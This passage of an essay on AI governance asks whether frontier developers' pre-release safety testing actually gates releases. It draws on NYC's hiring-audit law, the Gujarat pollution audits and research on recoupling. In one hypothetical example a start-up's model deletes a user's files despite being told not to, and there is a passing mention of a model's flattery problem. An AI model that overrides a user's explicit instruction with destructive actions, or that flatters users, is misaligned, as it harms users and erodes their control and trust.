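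The researchers couldn't see unpublished audits, so they couldn't prove that employers were hiding bad ones. Their list also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and they looked very early. But the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's first two years of enforcement was hardly more encouraging. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible city agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When they made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% never reached the agency. The agency could have asked another city office for technical help but didn't do so consistently, according to National Law Review.

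The law did have some effect. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York. But most employers seem to have treated the audit and the decision about what to do with the tool as separate matters.

Frontier AI developers would find it harder to disappear in this way, because there are only a few of them and critics noticed quickly when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. But they have just as much incentive to hide a bad result. A law that makes companies publish their results, and exposes them to lawsuits if the results are bad, gives them a reason to choose easy tests.

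### Telling a ritual from a gate

Outsiders can't observe whether a worse test result would have changed a release decision, so they have to judge from what the developer does before and after testing.

Readers can check whether the developer said in advance what result would stop or change the release. If it didn't, it can explain away any score. OpenAI's report on o3 gave no such result for biology, while its system card for GPT-6 Astra gave cutoffs. Cutoffs are only partly reassuring, because a developer can set them too high for any model to reach, or move them once a model reaches them.

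Whether a developer replaces tests that have become too easy also helps show why it is testing. It will switch to harder tests if it wants to learn something, but it has no reason to if it only needs a result to put in a table.

Another sign is whether someone outside the product team can stop a release. People who have promised customers a launch tend to find a reason to go ahead. The power has to be real, so it helps to know whether anyone has used it and what happened to them afterwards.

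The best evidence that testing is more than a ritual is that bad results have changed the developer's plans, because cancelling or delaying a product just for show would be expensive. A record with no delays or restrictions becomes suspicious only after many releases. If serious testing would lead a developer to delay or restrict one model in four, that developer would still have a 42% chance of getting through three releases without doing either (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). Over twelve releases, the chance falls to about 3%. Outsiders should also ask what the developer fixed during training, since a developer that catches faults early will have fewer launches to cancel.

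Imagine a large developer with a published safety framework, a 200-page system card, a contract with an outside evaluator and a yearly audit of its procedures. In the framework, the company promises to act if a model "meaningfully increases" a risk, but it doesn't say what score would show that. Its last four models all got nearly full marks on its main biology test, and its safety staff say that other evidence makes the scores less worrying. The head of product chairs the release committee, and the company has released all twelve of its models on the dates its marketing department chose. This company could satisfy a law like California's even though its testing shows every sign of being a ritual.

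A start-up down the road has no framework. Two engineers test each model for a few days with whatever tasks they can think of. Last spring their model deleted a user's files after the user had told it not to, and the engineers held it back for five weeks while they retrained it. The founders were annoyed but had agreed that either engineer could block a release. The engineers hadn't written down in advance what would make them block one.

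The start-up's tests are worse, but the results affect its decisions. It is probably the safer company to buy from when the faults are ones its engineers would recognise. It would do badly with dangers they know nothing about, since two programmers can't judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus is any good. Its safeguards also depend on those two people. If they leave, or a large investor insists on a date, no written rule will slow the next release. The large developer's paperwork is therefore worth more than it seems, because a new manager, a regulator or a journalist could one day hold the company to it.

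### Whether an empty procedure can become binding

Researchers who study organisations also have a term, recoupling, for when a procedure that people used to ignore begins to govern their work. In a 2010 study, the sociologist Tim Hallett described an American primary school where teachers had long paid lip service to accountability rules. A new principal, who had instructions to enforce the rules and both the authority and the wish to do so, began monitoring classrooms. Teachers changed how they worked, which caused a great deal of turmoil.

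A 2013 study by Duflo and colleagues of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat is a more rigorous example. *Null Compliance* cites it as evidence that auditors sometimes report false figures. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment, the researchers had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors became much more truthful and the factories they inspected cut their pollution, although the legal limit and the kind of audit stayed the same.

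Voluntary promises can become binding as well, but less reliably. Short and Toffel, whom Abdu and Jacobs cite on the limits of self-regulation, studied American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Sites were more likely to keep the promise where regulators inspected heavily, and less likely if they had poor records. This suggests that self-regulation in AI works best for the companies that need the least oversight, and that even those companies do better with some.

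Michael Power's *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021) argues that keeping records for auditors shapes how people in an organisation think and behave. This helps to explain why auditing keeps spreading, but Power says auditing may add value as well as destroy it. An engineer who has to write down why a low test score is credible may realise that the score is unreliable.

New York may soon find out whether its audit law can change what employers do. The city agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, plans for 71 more staff, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. A state law of December 2025 also expressly allows discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, without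 proof of intent, so a rejected candidate might use a bad audit in court. That gives employers more reason to replace a biased tool, but also more reason to hide the audit unless the agency can catch them. The city would need to know how many employers changed or dropped a tool after a bad result, because the number of published audits won't show which they chose.

OpenAI has already gone some way towards recoupling on its own. After the embarrassment over flattery in 2025, it agreed that bad results on behaviour could block a launch, and they later blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. A public failure seems to have led OpenAI to recouple, as the new principal led the school to. It is less clear what would keep the tests binding once the embarrassment fades. The European Commission could now inspect developers as heavily as American regulators inspected some of those industrial sites, but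 developers still choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.
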